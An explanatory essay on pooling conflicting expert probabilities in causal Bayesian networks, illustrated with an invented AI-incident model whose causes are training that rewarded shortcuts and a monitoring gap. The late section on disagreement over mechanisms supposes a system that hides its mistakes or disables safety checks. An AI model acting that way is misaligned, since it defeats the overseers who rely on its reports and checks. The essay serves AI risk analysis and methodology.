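# Combining Conflicting Expert Probabilities in Causal Models of AI Incidents

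## Causal risk networks and the probabilities experts must supply

A causal risk network is a diagram of the things that can lead to some harm. Arrows run from causes to effects, and probabilities measure how strongly each effect depends on its causes. Ecologists, doctors and security analysts use these networks to forecast harm and to infer the probable causes of an accident. The standard mathematical form is the Bayesian network, which came out of artificial intelligence research in the early 1980s. The computer scientist Judea Pearl coined the name in 1985, partly to stress that the input probabilities are subjective, meaning that each is somebody's degree of belief, as he recounts in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* (Pearl, 2009).

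A modeller can get probabilities by counting where good records exist, but often they don't. In *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, Drury, Barons and Smith (2025) cite a review of networks for environmental risk. Of the 69 networks whose builders named the source of their numbers, 18 relied on experts without learning from data, and another 41 combined the two. AI accidents also have a short record. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) suggest Bayesian networks for AI risk, with variables such as "AI is misaligned" and "Safeguards fail". To make up for the missing history, they recommend elicitation, which is structured questioning that turns an expert's beliefs into probabilities. But experts contradict one another, and sometimes themselves, so someone has to decide how to handle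 the conflicts.

### The diagram and its tables

A Bayesian network is a set of variables connected by arrows that form no loops. Each variable has a probability for every combination of states of its direct causes. In a purely statistical network, an arrow need only mean that one variable carries information about another. Pearl argues for drawing arrows from cause to effect because people judge causal links more reliably than bare associations, and because a causal diagram also predicts what would happen if someone intervened.

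Here is an invented example, which will serve throughout. A developer has released an AI system, and three things may or may not be true of it. R is "training rewarded shortcuts", so that the system earned credit for outputs that merely looked right. G is "a gap in monitoring". I is "incident". One arrow runs from R to I and another from G to I. No arrow joins R and G, which makes them independent: taken alone, news about the training tells an investigator nothing about the monitoring. This is an assumption, and possibly a bad one, since a developer in a hurry could easily end up with both problems. It does keep the arithmetic short. The probability of any full combination is a product of three terms:

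P(R, G, I) = P(R) × P(G) × P(I | R, G)

The vertical bar means "given". R and G have no causes in the diagram, so each needs a single number. I has two causes, so it needs a conditional probability table, which lists its probabilities in four rows, one for each combination of its causes' states. Three experts, each from a different developer, fill in the numbers.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
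|---|---|---|---|
| P(R), training rewarded shortcuts | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| P(G), gap in monitoring | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| P(I) with both causes | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| P(I) with R only | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| P(I) with G only | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| P(I) with neither | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A thinks rewarded shortcuts are common and dangerous and monitoring gaps are rare and mostly harmless. B thinks the reverse, and C treats the two causes alike. All three agree about a system with both problems and about a system with neither.

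Six numbers per expert is a very light load, but the load grows quickly. The number of rows in a table is the product of the numbers of states of the causes, so each extra two-state cause doubles the number of rows. Five two-state causes need 2⁵ = 32 rows, and five causes with three states each (say low, medium and high) need 3⁵ = 243. If the effect also has three states, each row needs two numbers, for a total of 486. In general, as Drury and colleagues write it, a variable with s states whose causes have s₁, s₂, …, sₙ states needs s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ × (s − 1) numbers.

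A medical example shows how many probabilities a real network can need. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities*, first presented in 1999, Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (2013) describe a network for cancer of the oesophagus that they built with two oncologists in the Netherlands. The part describing the tumour had 40 variables and needed about a thousand probabilities. One variable, the result of an ultrasound examination, alone needed 80. There were too few patient records to supply the numbers, and a thorough literature search found hardly anything usable.

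Eliciting probabilities from the two oncologists was also hard. They often could not imagine a hundred patients with some rare set of characteristics. Inferring probabilities from their choices between lotteries, a classic indirect method, was slow, and the doctors found it unethical to bet on some of the situations. The team eventually wrote each question in ordinary prose beside a vertical scale marked with both numbers and words. They then collected 150 to 200 probabilities an hour, although each two-hour interview took the interviewers about ten hours to prepare. Van der Gaag and colleagues regarded the results as rough first estimates, to be refined wherever the network's output proved sensitive to them.

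Experts tend to find drawing the diagram easier than supplying the numbers, since they can draw it through ordinary conversation about what affects what. Drury, Barons and Smith (2025) say in *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures* that the numbers are the heaviest burden, because there are so many of them and each concerns several conditions at once. Experts also become more prone to bias as they tire. Modellers can use shortcuts to fill a large table from a few answers, but these require assumptions about how the causes combine.

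The wording of the questions also matters. Renooij (2001), in *Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks*, warns that people who don't know the notation easily mix up the two sides of the vertical bar. A usable question for the second row of A's table would be something like, "Consider a system whose training rewarded shortcuts and whose monitoring has no gap. How likely is an incident?" A real study would also have to specify a time period and define "incident", or the answers would mean little.

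### Disagreement and incoherence

Two experts disagree when they give different probabilities for the same thing, as A and B do with 0.8 and 0.2 for R. Incoherence, by contrast, occurs when probabilities from a single source together violate the rules of probability.

Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978) give an example in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, in which one of the three estimated what another would eventually die of. The probabilities were 0.33 for heart failure, 0.27 for cancer, 0.23 for any other disease and 0.12 for unnatural causes. These cover every possibility, so they should add up to 1, but they add up to 0.95. The same person also gave probabilities assuming the death would be natural, which were 0.41 for heart failure and 0.31 for cancer. The ratio of heart failure to cancer should be the same in both sets of answers, because both are natural deaths, but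 it was 1.22 in the first and 1.32 in the second.

The invented table cannot show incoherence of this kind, because none of its six numbers constrains another, so any six numbers between 0 and 1 define a coherent network of this shape. Incoherence appears only when an interviewer asks a seventh question whose answer the six already fix. Suppose someone asks A directly how probable it is that training rewarded shortcuts, given an incident, and A answers 0.7. The six numbers in A's column imply 0.99, so at least one of A's seven answers has to change. An interviewer who asks only for what the network needs will never discover this conflict, and an interviewer with a thousand probabilities to collect will be strongly tempted to ask for nothing more. Renooij recommends some easy checks, such as whether the probabilities of all the states of a variable add up to one, whether the differences between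 rows look right to the expert, and whether the finished network gives sensible answers when someone enters an observation.

Coherence also doesn't guarantee accuracy, so A, B and C could all be wrong even though all three are coherent. Lindley and colleagues distinguish coherence from calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives a two-thirds chance of rain on a set of days and it rains on only half of them, the forecaster is badly calibrated, even if the forecasts are coherent.

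The same three authors point out that the two problems look formally alike, since two conflicting estimates of one probability need reconciling whether they come from two people or from one person who thought about the matter in two ways. In practice the problems are very different. Logic requires an expert who sees an incoherence in their own estimates to revise at least one of them, but A and B can study each other's columns without either finding a mistake.

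A and B may not disagree. If A's 0.8 describes training at A's company and B's 0.2 describes training at B's, both could be correct, and any formula for averaging them would combine answers to two different questions. The same problem arises with "a gap in monitoring", which a company that logs everything may define far more strictly than one that samples a few conversations. Renooij advises choosing experts who helped to draw the diagram, because others may have different definitions of its variables in mind.

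### Which cause, once the incident has happened

The experts supply probabilities that run from cause to effect. After an accident, people want to go the other way. The root-cause query is the question of how probable a given cause is once the incident has happened, in symbols P(R | I), and Bayes' rule answers it:

P(R | I) = P(I | R) × P(R) / P(I)

Expert A's calculation has four steps. The first two average over whether the monitoring has a gap, to which A assigns a probability of 0.2.

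1. If training rewarded shortcuts, the probability of an incident is 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.32.
2. If it did not, the probability is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.018.
3. The overall probability of an incident is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 0.018 = 0.2596.
4. The part of this that involves R is 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.256, so P(R | I) = 0.256 / 0.2596 ≈ 0.99.

The same steps give 0.066 / 0.2596 ≈ 0.25 for B and 0.125 / 0.1525 ≈ 0.82 for C. A is almost certain that training rewarded shortcuts, while B thinks the odds are about three to one against it.

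It is better to ask experts for the probabilities in the table than for P(R | I) directly, because probabilities from cause to effect tend to stay the same when circumstances change. Pearl illustrates the difference with a casino. Someone at the next gaming table calls out "twelve", and you wonder whether the game is dice or roulette. Anyone can work out that the chance of a twelve is 1/36 with two dice and 1/38 on the wheel. Hardly anyone could judge offhand the reverse probability, that the game is dice given a twelve, because it also depends on how many dice tables and roulette wheels the casino has.

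Bayes' rule also shows where A and B disagree. An expert's odds on R after the incident are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an incident is with R than without it. A's initial odds are 4 to 1 in favour and B's are 1 to 4, so they differ by a factor of 16. A's likelihood ratio is 0.32 / 0.018, or about 17.8, and B's is 0.33 / 0.242, or about 1.4, so these differ by a factor of about 13. On a logarithmic scale, roughly half of the disagreement is therefore about how common rewarded shortcuts are, and the other half is about how much they raise the probability of an incident. An audit of training runs could settle the first question but not the second.

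The two causes start out independent but become dependent once the incident is known to have happened. Suppose investigators establish that the monitoring had no gap. This rules out the explanation B favoured, and B's probability for R rises from 0.25 to 0.56. A's probability barely changes because A already blamed the training. This is explaining away in reverse, in which evidence against one cause of a known event makes the other cause more probable.

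Experts can agree on how dangerous a system is and still give opposite advice about what to fix. A and B both put the overall probability of an incident at 0.2596, so comparing only their forecasts would suggest that they agree. But they disagree about what would happen if the developer stopped rewarding shortcuts. Because R has no causes in the diagram, the probability of an incident after this change is the probability given that R is absent, which is 0.018 according to A's numbers and 0.242 according to B's. A would expect the change to remove nearly all of the danger, while B would expect it to do almost nothing. The two figures swap for closing the monitoring gap.

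### Would the incident have happened anyway?

Suppose investigators confirm from the records that training rewarded shortcuts and that monitoring had a gap. The probability of R is then 1, which answers the root-cause query. People will still argue about whether R was to blame, that is, whether the incident would have happened without it.

That is a counterfactual question, about a world that did not occur. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, a causal model entails probabilities for such claims. A conditional probability table alone does not. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, first presented in 2000, use a measure that Pearl had introduced shortly before, the probability of necessity. This is the probability that the effect would have been absent without the cause, given that both occurred. They show that frequencies alone do not determine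 it, even when there is no confounding, but that it can be determined with two further assumptions.

- *Exogeneity*, or no confounding. Whatever led the developer to reward shortcuts did not also affect the chance of an incident by some other route. A rushed release that led to both shortcuts and thin testing would break this assumption.
- *Monotonicity*, or no prevention. Rewarding shortcuts never stops an incident that would otherwise have happened.

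Under both assumptions the probability of necessity, for a system with a monitoring gap, is

[P(I | R, G) − P(I | not R, G)] / P(I | R, G)

For A this is (0.40 − 0.05) / 0.40 = 0.875, for B (0.40 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 0.25, and for C (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.40 = 0.75. B's answer to the root-cause query was also about 0.25, but this is a coincidence. That figure was B's probability that R was present, while this one assumes R was present.

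Counting shows why the assumptions matter. By B's numbers, 100 systems with a monitoring gap would have 40 incidents if shortcuts were rewarded and 30 if they were not. If rewarding shortcuts never prevents an incident (monotonicity), the 30 systems are among the 40, so only the other 10 owe their incident to R, and the probability of necessity is 10/40, or 0.25. But the same numbers also fit a case in which rewarding shortcuts causes incidents in 40 systems that would otherwise have had none and prevents them in 30 others, perhaps by leaving those systems too incompetent to carry through something harmful. None of the 40 incidents would then have happened without R, so the probability of necessity is 1. No amount of ordinary data could distinguish the two cases, because both predict 40 incidents with R and 30 without. Tian and Pearl prove that, without monotonicity, the formula gives only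 a lower bound. The upper bound is 1 for all three experts.

In a third story, nothing about a system settles beforehand whether it will have an incident, and the outcome is pure chance. Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, show that simple independence assumptions are enough to fix a single value for the probability of necessity. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, assume that the mechanisms are truly random and that the diagram leaves out no causes. Removing R then means drawing the outcome again at random, and the probability of necessity is the probability of no incident without R. Of B's 40 systems with incidents, 28 would have had no incident on the second draw.

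| Assumption about R, in a system with a monitoring gap | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| R never prevents an incident | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| R may prevent some incidents | 0.875 to 1 | 0.25 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 |
| Pure chance, no missing causes | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The choice between monotonicity and pure chance makes little practical difference for A and C, but for B it determines whether the cause was "more probable than not" responsible for the harm, a test courts often use. Under B's own probabilities, the cause fails that test if we assume monotonicity and passes if we assume pure chance. The six probabilities alone don't show which of the two B believes.

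The pure-chance figures also assume that the diagram leaves out no causes. That is a strong assumption for a diagram with only two causes, since real incidents have many more. Watson and Beckers prove that if hidden causes are allowed, without further restrictions on how they work, an indeterministic world yields the same bounds as a deterministic one. B's range is then 0.25 to 1 again, as long as R itself is free of confounding.

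## What can be proved about averaging experts' probabilities

Replacing the three networks with one means combining the columns for A, B and C into a single column. The obvious way is to average them, but there are different kinds of average and different things to average: the entries in the tables, the probabilities of whole scenarios, or the experts' final answers to the root-cause query. Mathematicians have proved a good deal about what each choice preserves. Most of their theorems are negative, in that no rule has all the properties people would like. The example helps to show how much this matters when combining real numbers, which is less clear.

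### Two kinds of average

The linear pool is a weighted arithmetic average. If expert i has weight wᵢ and gives a possibility x the probability Pᵢ(x), the pooled probability is

P(x) = w₁ × P₁(x) + … + wₙ × Pₙ(x)

The logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric average. It multiplies the experts' probabilities together, each raised to the power of that expert's weight, and then divides by a constant so that the possibilities sum to one:

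P(x) = P₁(x)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(x)^wₙ / (the sum of this product over all possibilities)

The weights are never negative and sum to one. Organisers can give more weight to experts with better records, but here A, B and C get a third each.

In the table's row for a system with R only, the experts put the probability of an incident at 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10. The linear pool gives 0.15. For the logarithmic pool, the geometric average of the three numbers is 0.114, and the geometric average of their complements (0.70, 0.95 and 0.90) is 0.843. The two averages sum to 0.957, so the pooled probability is 0.114 / 0.957, or about 0.12.

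A single extreme answer has far more influence on the logarithmic pool than on the linear pool. If B had put P(R) at 0.001 instead of 0.2, the linear pool for R would fall from 0.50 to 0.43, and the logarithmic pool from 0.50 to 0.14. If B had answered zero, the logarithmic pool would be zero whatever A and C thought, and no later evidence could raise it. Anyone using this pool should make sure that experts who answer "zero" mean "impossible".

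The table below shows the results of applying five procedures to the example. The "joint distribution" is the list of probabilities for all eight combinations of R, G and I.

| Procedure | P(R and G) | P(I) | P(R given I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool of each table entry | 0.250 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| Linear pool of the joint distributions | 0.190 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Linear pool of the final answers | 0.190 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
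| Logarithmic pool of the joint distributions | 0.255 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Logarithmic pool of each table row | 0.250 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

The answers to the root-cause query range from 0.67 to 0.81, but the choice of experts changes the answer more. Averaging the joint distributions gives 0.46 without expert A and 0.92 without expert B.

### Pool first or update first

Two of the properties people want concern the order of operations. The first involves marginals. A marginal is the probability of a single event, such as an incident, summed over all the combinations that include it. A pooling method agrees with marginals if pooling the experts' marginals gives the same result as pooling their joint distributions and then summing. The linear pool has this property because the order of additions makes no difference.

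The logarithmic pool can give a different probability for R depending on whether G is included. Suppose the incident has happened and each expert has updated. Pooling their probabilities for the four combinations of R and G, then summing over G, gives 0.81 for R. Pooling only their probabilities for R, which are 0.99, 0.25 and 0.82, gives 0.83.

The second property is agreement with updating, which statisticians call external Bayesianity. Pooling the experts' beliefs and then updating on shared evidence must give the same result as letting each expert update first and then pooling. This time the logarithmic pool has the property and the linear pool doesn't, which is why the table has both 0.67 and 0.69. *Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs* (Faria and Smith, 1997) supports the requirement with an observation by Howard Raiffa, a pioneer of decision analysis,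 that if the order matters, experts can try to gain influence by insisting that their opinions be pooled before an experiment's outcome is known.

The logarithmic pool passes, but only if the weights sum to one, as *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) notes. Updating on shared evidence multiplies every expert's probabilities by the same likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence under each possibility. The pool then raises that likelihood to the power of the sum of the weights, so weights that sum to one leave it unchanged. If three experts each had a weight of one, the same evidence would count three times.

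Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved under some regularity conditions that the logarithmic pool is the only rule with this property, but the theorem concerns people who share a likelihood. A, B and C do not, since their likelihood ratios for R differ. The guarantee still holds if the organiser pools the experts' probabilities for all eight combinations, because everyone agrees that an incident rules out the four combinations in which none occurs. It does not apply if the organiser pools only the experts' beliefs about the causes and then looks for a likelihood to update on.

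*Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (Pennock and Wellman, 2013, first presented in 1999) sets out the known results for rules that respect unanimity, meaning that if all the experts have the same joint distribution, the pool returns it. Among these rules, only linear pools agree with marginals and only logarithmic pools agree with updating. Genest showed that a rule can agree with both only by making one expert a dictator, whose opinion always becomes the group's.

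Not everyone thinks this is a problem. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites an objection from Lindley, and from Genest and Zidek, that a pooled distribution is nobody's belief and so need not behave like one person's. That seems fair for a forecast that someone will read once. It is less convincing for a network that investigators will keep adding evidence to, because they will treat the result as if it were one person's belief.

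The linear pool's failure also has a sensible interpretation. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C has the right numbers, and each is equally likely to be that one. The linear pool of the joint distributions describes this situation. An incident is then evidence about which expert is right. A and B each give it a probability of 0.26 and C gives it 0.15, so the weights change from a third each to 39%, 39% and 23%. Averaging the experts' final answers with the new weights gives 0.67, while averaging them with the original weights gives 0.69. For these numbers, the difference of 0.02 is too small to matter.

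### Losing an independence that everyone accepts

A, B and C all treat R and G as independent, but averaging their joint distributions makes the two causes dependent. A and B each give R and G together a probability of 0.16, and C gives 0.25, so the average is 0.19. The pooled probabilities of R and G are both 0.5, so independence would require 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, work out when this happens with two experts. Their experts agree that drought and political instability are independent causes of famine but disagree about how probable each is. With equal weights, the average preserves independence only if

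(P₁(D) − P₂(D)) × (P₁(I) − P₂(I)) = 0

where D is drought and I is instability. In other words, the experts must agree exactly about at least one of the two. The size of the violation is a quarter of this product. In one of Pennock and Wellman's examples, the experts give 0.5 and 0.8 for one event and 0.5 and 0.6 for the other, so the average for both together is 0.365 instead of 0.3575. Hardly anyone would notice. The violation in the running example is eight times as large because A and B disagree strongly about both causes and in opposite directions.

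The averaged joint distribution can also mislead someone who is choosing what to fix. It gives a probability of 0.15 for an incident given that R is absent. The experts' predictions of the risk if the developer stopped rewarding shortcuts are 0.018, 0.242 and 0.055, which average 0.105. The 0.15 is higher because finding that R is absent supports B, who thought R was rare and thinks systems without it are still dangerous, whereas removing R on purpose gives no evidence about which expert is right. Anyone predicting the effect of a fix should therefore calculate it in each expert's network and average the results.

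Perhaps a cleverer rule could avoid the problem. Pennock and Wellman prove that none can, given four assumptions:

- The rule preserves every independence between two of the model's variables that all the experts accept.
- It respects unanimity.
- No expert is a dictator.
- Before rescaling, the pooled probability of a full combination depends only on the experts' probabilities for that combination.

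In the proof, the first and last assumptions force the rule to be a linear pool plus a constant, and unanimity makes the constant zero. But a linear pool fails to preserve independence even between two events, as the drought example shows. Without unanimity, a useless rule satisfies the remaining assumptions by ignoring the experts and giving every combination the same probability.

An earlier theorem by Genest and Wagner assumed that the rule preserves all independencies, including contrived ones between elaborate combinations of events, an assumption one could dismiss as excessive. Pennock and Wellman's version assumes only that the rule preserves independencies between the variables themselves, which is much harder to dismiss.

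The logarithmic pool does better, but it still makes R and G slightly dependent. In the example it gives R and G together a probability of 0.255. This dependence comes from the experts' disagreement about I. In each of the rows for R only and G only, the geometric averages sum to 0.957. In the other two rows the experts agree, so the averages sum to one. The pool rescales only once, across all eight combinations, so it does not make up the shortfall in particular rows. Systems with exactly one cause therefore lose about 4% of their probability relative to systems with both or neither.

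That changes the root-cause answer from 0.80 to 0.81, so the violation has little practical effect here. It could matter more elsewhere, since a row for which two experts gave 0.95 and 0.05 would lose 56%.

Pennock and Wellman also prove a positive result about Markov networks, which are diagrams with plain lines instead of arrows. Two variables have no line between them if they are independent once all the other variables are known. If the experts agree on such a diagram, the logarithmic pool preserves it. If they don't, the pool fits the diagram that contains every line any of them drew. For example, if the experts agree on a causal chain from A to B to C, then A and C are still independent in the pool once B is known.

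R and G are not safe, because they become dependent once the incident is known. The Markov network for the example therefore has a line between them and does not show their independence. Any incident with several possible causes has this pattern, so the theorem does not cover the independencies that a model of incidents is most likely to contain.

*Aggregating Learned Probabilistic Beliefs* (Maynard-Reid and Chajewska, 2013; first presented in 2001) shows that a group can be right to lose an independence that all its members accept. The result is for experts who learned their probabilities by counting cases, each from a separate set. If each expert's weight is their share of the cases, the linear pool of the joint distributions is exactly what one person would have learned from all the cases. Bradley and colleagues, by contrast, think that a group should not overrule an independence that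 all its members accept for causal reasons.

In their example, two experts see six cases each. The first expert sees both events in one case, only the first event in one, only the second in two and neither in two. The second expert's counts, in the same order, are two, one, two and one. The events are independent in each set of six but not in the combined twelve, so both experts were wrong about independence, and pooling their cases corrects the error.

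Maynard-Reid and Chajewska also tested a method based on the linear pool on simulated data. They drew samples from two known networks, one of them a 37-variable model for monitoring intensive-care patients, and had two simulated experts learn from separate samples. The pooled network was more accurate than either expert's and fairly close to what a learner with all the data would have found. In another test, the simulated experts were doctors in San Francisco and Cincinnati whose patients differed in how often they smoked or had visited Asia. Pooling described the combined population much more accurately than either doctor did.

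The doctors' case suggests how to interpret the 0.19. If A, B and C are describing their own companies, and each company builds a third of the systems, then 0.19 is correct for a system picked at random. Companies that often reward shortcuts would tend to have good monitoring, so R and G would be dependent across the industry even if they were independent within each company. If the three are describing the same system, the dependence comes only from their disagreement, and nobody should interpret it causally. An organiser can ask the experts which they are describing.

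### Pooling table by table

The simplest way to preserve the diagram is to average the experts' tables entry by entry. The result has no arrow between R and G, so they remain independent. But this approach also fails. Pennock and Wellman prove, under weaker assumptions than before, that no rule can work within each table separately, respect unanimity, avoid a dictator and also depend only on the experts' joint distributions.

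The last condition matters most. In their example, an arrow runs from a first event to a second, and averaging the experts' probability tables gives a probability of 0.30 that both events occur. They then reverse the arrow in both experts' networks and recalculate the tables so that neither expert's joint distribution changes. Averaging the new tables gives 0.33.

This objection is serious if the arrows are only a convenient way to write a joint distribution, but much weaker if they represent causes. Nobody who thinks that rewarded shortcuts cause incidents would accept the reversed arrow as an equally good description, so a pooling rule may reasonably depend on the arrows' direction. For this reason, Bradley and colleagues recommend pooling table by table once the group has settled on the arrows.

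Another advantage of pooling tables is that an expert's weight can vary by question. Someone pooling tables can give climatologists most of the weight on rainfall and political scientists most of the weight on conflict, whereas a linear pool of joint distributions has to keep each expert's weight the same on every question.

However, averaging can cause a problem even when no arrows are reversed. Averaging only A's and B's tables gives a network in which the probability of an incident is 0.19, although both A and B put it at 0.26. They blame different causes, but each thinks the cause they blame is common, and averaging each number separately does not preserve that agreement.

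This could easily matter in practice, especially if the experts know roughly how often incidents occur and chose their other probabilities to match that rate. An analyst can easily detect it by comparing the pooled network's probability of an incident with the experts' own.

Faria and Smith examine a more sophisticated version, which applies the logarithmic pool to each row of each table and lets the weights differ from one variable to another. They show that, under two restrictions, it preserves the agreed structure and agrees with updating. First, any two direct causes of the same variable must have an arrow between them, which rules out the example's diagram unless someone adds an arrow from R to G. Second, the evidence must bear on each variable given its direct causes, as in an experiment where the causes are already known. An incident whose cause is still unknown does not provide this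 kind of evidence. Adding the missing arrow also removes the second restriction here, but the group must then pool and update the tables in an agreed order, from effects back to causes. In the example, the pooled rows give 0.80.

The remaining option is to leave the experts' networks unchanged and average only their answers. *Prior and Posterior Linear Pooling for Combining Expert Opinions* (Farr, Ruggeri and Mengersen, 2018) compares this with averaging the tables, using a 49-variable network about how people find their way through airports and survey responses from 99 people. Averaging the tables produced one network that was quick to query. It gave a probability of effective wayfinding of 0.81 overall and 0.75 for inexperienced female travellers. Averaging the answers requires entering each new piece of evidence into 99 networks, though with modern software this is only a minor inconvenience.

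Farr and colleagues list the loss of the diagram's independencies as a drawback of averaging tables, but it seems to be a drawback of averaging final answers instead. A network built from averaged tables automatically satisfies its own diagram, whereas averaged answers may not fit any single network with that diagram. They are right that averaging the tables hides how much people disagreed. With A, B and C, someone who averages the final answers sees 0.99, 0.25 and 0.82 before combining them, and these are more informative than their average, 0.69.

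Pennock and Wellman prove that finding the table entries for a linear pool of joint distributions is NP-hard, even when the experts share a diagram, so no known method is fast for every large network. But because the linear pool agrees with marginals, one can get the same conditional probability without computing those tables, by averaging each of two marginals across the experts' separate networks and dividing one average by the other.

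### Treating the experts' statements as data

All of these rules treat the experts symmetrically, apart from their weights. Bayesian combination drops the symmetry. A decision-maker starts with their own probabilities, treats what the experts say as evidence, and updates on it with Bayes' rule:

P(x | the statements) is proportional to P(the statements | x) × P(x)

Suppose an incident has occurred, and a decision-maker considers R as likely as not before hearing from A, B or C. A then says 0.99, B says 0.25 and C says 0.82. The decision-maker has to judge how likely each expert's answer would be if R were present, relative to how likely it would be if R were absent. Perhaps the ratios are 3 for A, ½ for B and 2 for C. If the answers are independent given whether R is present, the odds become 3 × ½ × 2 = 3 to 1, so the probability is 0.75. But if the decision-maker has noticed that A blames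 training for every incident, A's ratio is 1 and the odds are even. A's 0.99 then has no effect on the result, a correction that no average with fixed weights can make.

The impossibility theorems are not a problem for this method, because the result is one person's belief and is coherent if that person is. But, as Pennock and Wellman point out, the decision-maker needs a joint distribution over everything the experts might say. For three experts with six numbers each, that means judging how 18 statements would vary together under each state of the world, which is harder than the experts' own task. The method also requires choosing whose prior to use, and competing developers may not agree on a decision-maker.

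Modellers can make this manageable with simplifying assumptions. Farr, Mengersen and colleagues (2020) propose a measurement error model for Bayesian networks, which treats each expert's answer as a noisy reading of one true probability. This assumption is natural for doctors discussing the same disease. It fails if A and B are describing different companies, because there is then no single true probability.

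If the experts have independent private evidence, averaging of any kind is too cautious. If three people each found a different clue pointing to R, the group should be more confident than any one of them. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* credits the economist Franz Dietrich with showing that, under a model of independent information, the right rule is to multiply the experts' probabilities instead of averaging them. Multiplying the final odds on R from A, B and C gives 110 to 1, compared with 4.8 to 1 for their geometric average. But 110 to 1 is far too high here, because all three experts updated on the same incident and multiplying counts it three times. Researchers who read the same papers also share much of their other evidence.

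### When experts draw different arrows

So far the experts have agreed on the diagram. If they don't, one could let them vote on each arrow, but Bradley and colleagues show how this can go wrong. They imagine three experts on famine, with these causal chains:

- The first thinks that crop yields affect famine, which affects political conflict.
- The second thinks that famine affects conflict, which affects crop yields.
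- The third thinks that conflict affects crop yields, which affect famine.

Each of the three arrows gets two votes out of three, so the majority's diagram runs in a loop, even though no individual expert's diagram does. A Bayesian network cannot contain such a loop.

This is an instance of a general theorem. With three or more variables, any unbiased rule that can combine every set of loop-free diagrams and always produces a loop-free result must adopt the same expert's diagram every time. A rule is unbiased if it decides on each arrow using only the experts' opinions about that arrow and does not favour including it or leaving it out.

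Requiring more than a simple majority for each arrow can prevent loops. Bradley and colleagues show that a threshold guarantees a loop-free result only if it exceeds (m − 1)/m of the experts, where m is the number of variables. With 12 experts and 10 variables, an arrow would need 11 votes. Unless there are more experts than variables, the vote must be unanimous. Real networks often have dozens of variables, so a threshold this high would usually leave very few arrows.

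The theorem is less of an obstacle in practice than it looks, because it concerns a guarantee against the worst case. An organiser can take a majority vote and then check the result for loops. Loops cannot arise if the experts agree on the order of events and allow arrows only from earlier to later. For AI incidents much of that order is obvious, as training comes before release and release before the incident. An incident may well lead a developer to improve its monitoring, but the modeller can avoid a loop by treating monitoring before and after the incident as two variables.

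If the order is unclear, the group can decide on the arrows one at a time and reject any that would close a loop. The result then depends on which arrows the group considers first, so whoever chooses the sequence could manipulate the result. Zennaro and Ivanovska (2018), in *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models*, limit that choice by starting with the arrows closest to the predicted outcome and working backwards.

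Two other difficulties that Bradley and colleagues raise are probably more common than loops. First, experts may agree that one thing leads to another but disagree about how. Suppose all three experts think that rewarded shortcuts (R) lead to incidents (I), but A thinks this is because the system hides its mistakes, B because it disables safety checks, and C because users come to trust it too much. No arrow gets more than one vote, so a majority vote would leave R unconnected to I, even though all three experts think R leads to I. Bradley and colleagues offer no solution to this problem.

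Second, an expert who lost the vote still has to fill in the tables. For example, someone who thinks that crop yields don't affect conflict may have to give the probability of severe conflict given low yields. The expert could answer based on how the two are correlated, what would happen if someone changed the yields, or what they would believe if the group's diagram were right. These can be three different numbers, so the question has to specify which one to give.

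Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020), in *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, instead merge only compatible models. Their models use equations instead of probability tables, so background factors determine every outcome. Roughly, two models are compatible if, for each variable they share, one model has at least as much detail about its causes as the other, and both agree on how it responds to changes in the other shared variables. The merged model uses the more detailed account of each variable. Alrajeh and colleagues prove that the merged model has no loops and preserves the conclusions of both originals. Their method avoids the impossibility theorem partly because it doesn't merge incompatible models and partly because it gives up neutrality, since an arrow between two variables that both experts consider appears in the merged model only if both experts draw it.

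The paper's examples give mixed evidence about how often real models would be compatible. Two of the famine models are incompatible because one expert thinks that conflict causes famine directly and the other thinks it does so only through crop yields. Two models of radicalisation in prisons, one for Pennsylvania and one for Texas, differ about what undermines order and are compatible only under a looser definition. Two models of domestic violence can be merged, but Alrajeh and colleagues have to assume that their equations would match, because the models' original creators gave none. The method also assumes that experts who use the same name for a variable mean the same thing by it, but researchers at different developers may not.

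Breaking models into parts looks more promising. Alrajeh and colleagues discuss the inquiries into the deaths of two abused children in Britain, Peter Connelly and Victoria Climbié. In the first case, each expert knew about one part of the system, such as the police or the medical services. The model of the second case needs an additional part for the family's church, but some parts of the first model can be reused. An incident model could have separate parts for training, monitoring and use, so that experts who disagreed about one part could still merge the others.

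When whole models conflict, Alrajeh and colleagues assign probabilities to them. In a famine example, the decision-maker gives three experts' models a 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 chance of being right. The first model is incompatible with the other two. The second and third can be merged, and the result is the same as the third. The decision-maker assumes the experts' chances of being right are independent, multiplies them to find the probability of each set of experts being right, discards the impossible sets and rescales the rest to sum to 1. This gives the first model a probability of 0.14, the second 0.32 and the third 0.54. The chance that a given measure would work is the total probability of the models in which it works. For example, only the third model includes government corruption, so the chance that fighting corruption would reduce famine is 0.54.

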